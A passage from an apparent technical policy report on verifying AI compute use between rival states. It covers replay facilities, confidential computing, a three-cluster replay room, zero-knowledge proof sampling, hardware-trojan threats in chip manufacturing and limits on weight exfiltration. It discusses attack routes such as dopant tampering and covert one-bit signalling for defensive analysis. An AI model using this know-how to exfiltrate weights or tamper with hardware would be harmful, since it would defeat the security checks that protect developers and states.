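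### Whether the replay facility brings TEEs back

The replay facility has to process the prover's weights and customer data. Cankaya and colleagues leave the facility's design open but refer to a 2026 proposal by Tlaie Boria for a confidential-computing facility, where the prover would replay the work under attestation. If the verifier had no other check on the result, the verifier would again depend on a TEE's firmware.

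That dependence would be less risky than relying on TEEs throughout the prover's data centre. The facility needs few machines and both sides can guard them, which makes it much harder to install an interposer. But guards cannot detect a backdoor in the vendor's firmware, so rival states might still reject each other's TEEs.

Cankaya's draft proposes a replay room without a shared TEE. The room is inside the prover's data centre, cut off from all other networks, and contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware, software and suppliers. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust a different cluster. The clusters all receive the same data, and a result leaves the room only if they agree on it. The verifier can believe the result because the cluster it trusts also reached it, and the prover can confirm that the message contains nothing but the result.

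The verifier may not have its own AI chips that are fast enough for this work. In the draft, a small computer that the verifier trusts can instead use an untrusted AI chip, giving it the inputs but not the output that the prover claimed, so the chip has to do the calculation to produce a match. This fails if the prover can send the chip the claimed output another way, for example by hiding it in the inputs. The verifier could simulate the chip on hardware it trusts, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that this takes around 10,000 times as much computing and would be practical only on a very small scale.

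Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for a replay room. They are too slow to cover every request, but the verifier needs only a sample. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. According to Cankaya's draft, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests to a 200,000-GPU fleet broke the rules. Larger models would need more GPUs for the same confidence, and these proofs do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

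So the replay facility does not have to rely on a TEE. But governments in a hurry might still choose confidential computing, because they can already buy it, while the three-cluster room is still a draft.

### Why two rivals can hardly share a trusted chip

Two states could do without much of this machinery if they had a processor they both trusted. Even if its design were open, they would have to confirm that the factory had followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to detect tampering from design through manufacture and finds that no single technique gives enough protection.

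Attackers have many opportunities to tamper with a chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains that most companies that design chips send the layout to a separate manufacturer and must trust it to make exactly what they ordered. Cankaya and colleagues cite three threats from the survey: malicious circuits in a design block bought from another company, changes to the impurities that control how transistors behave, and a different chip substituted inside the package. Nobody can patch these after manufacture. Changing the impurities is especially hard to detect because it adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged.

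The most conclusive inspections involve opening a chip and examining it layer by layer, which usually destroys it. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), these methods also take so much time and equipment that laboratories usually reserve them for small samples and suspicious parts. Sampling could reveal that a factory had altered many chips, but it would probably miss one altered chip meant for a particular replay room.

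In their survey, Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several checks, applying the strictest to the chips whose compromise would do the most damage, and having neutral third parties do the verification. Cankaya is more pessimistic, noting in a draft that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The survey's approach could still help each state check the processors on its own side, which it must be able to trust for the network-tap design to work.

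### Why this does not work for hiding weights

In the network-tap design, the prover may read everything in its own data centre and must store a copy of the traffic. A developer that rents servers wants to hide its weights from the data centre's operator, which is the prover in this design. A gateway on the network would not stop a dishonest operator that can read the weights in memory, because the operator can copy them to a disk and carry the disk out of the building. The protection has to come from the chip that holds the weights in plaintext, and therefore from its firmware.

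Adding computers, like buying from several vendors, makes a false result less likely to get through but makes the weights harder to protect. Suppose each of the three clusters in the replay room has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. A false result can get through only if all three are compromised, a 0.1% chance. But all three process the weights, and there is a 27% chance that at least one is compromised. The sealed room then has to keep that cluster from sending the weights out. Even if the room does this, a compromised cluster can signal one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, which blocks the result. This is too slow for copying a terabyte of weights, but a short secret might get out.

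A developer that guards its own data centre could still use replay to strengthen a cap on outbound data. At a million tokens a second, as in the earlier example, a thief who could use all 4 bytes of every token would extract a terabyte in less than three days. If replay limited the thief to 0.1 bits per token, the same theft would take about two and a half years.
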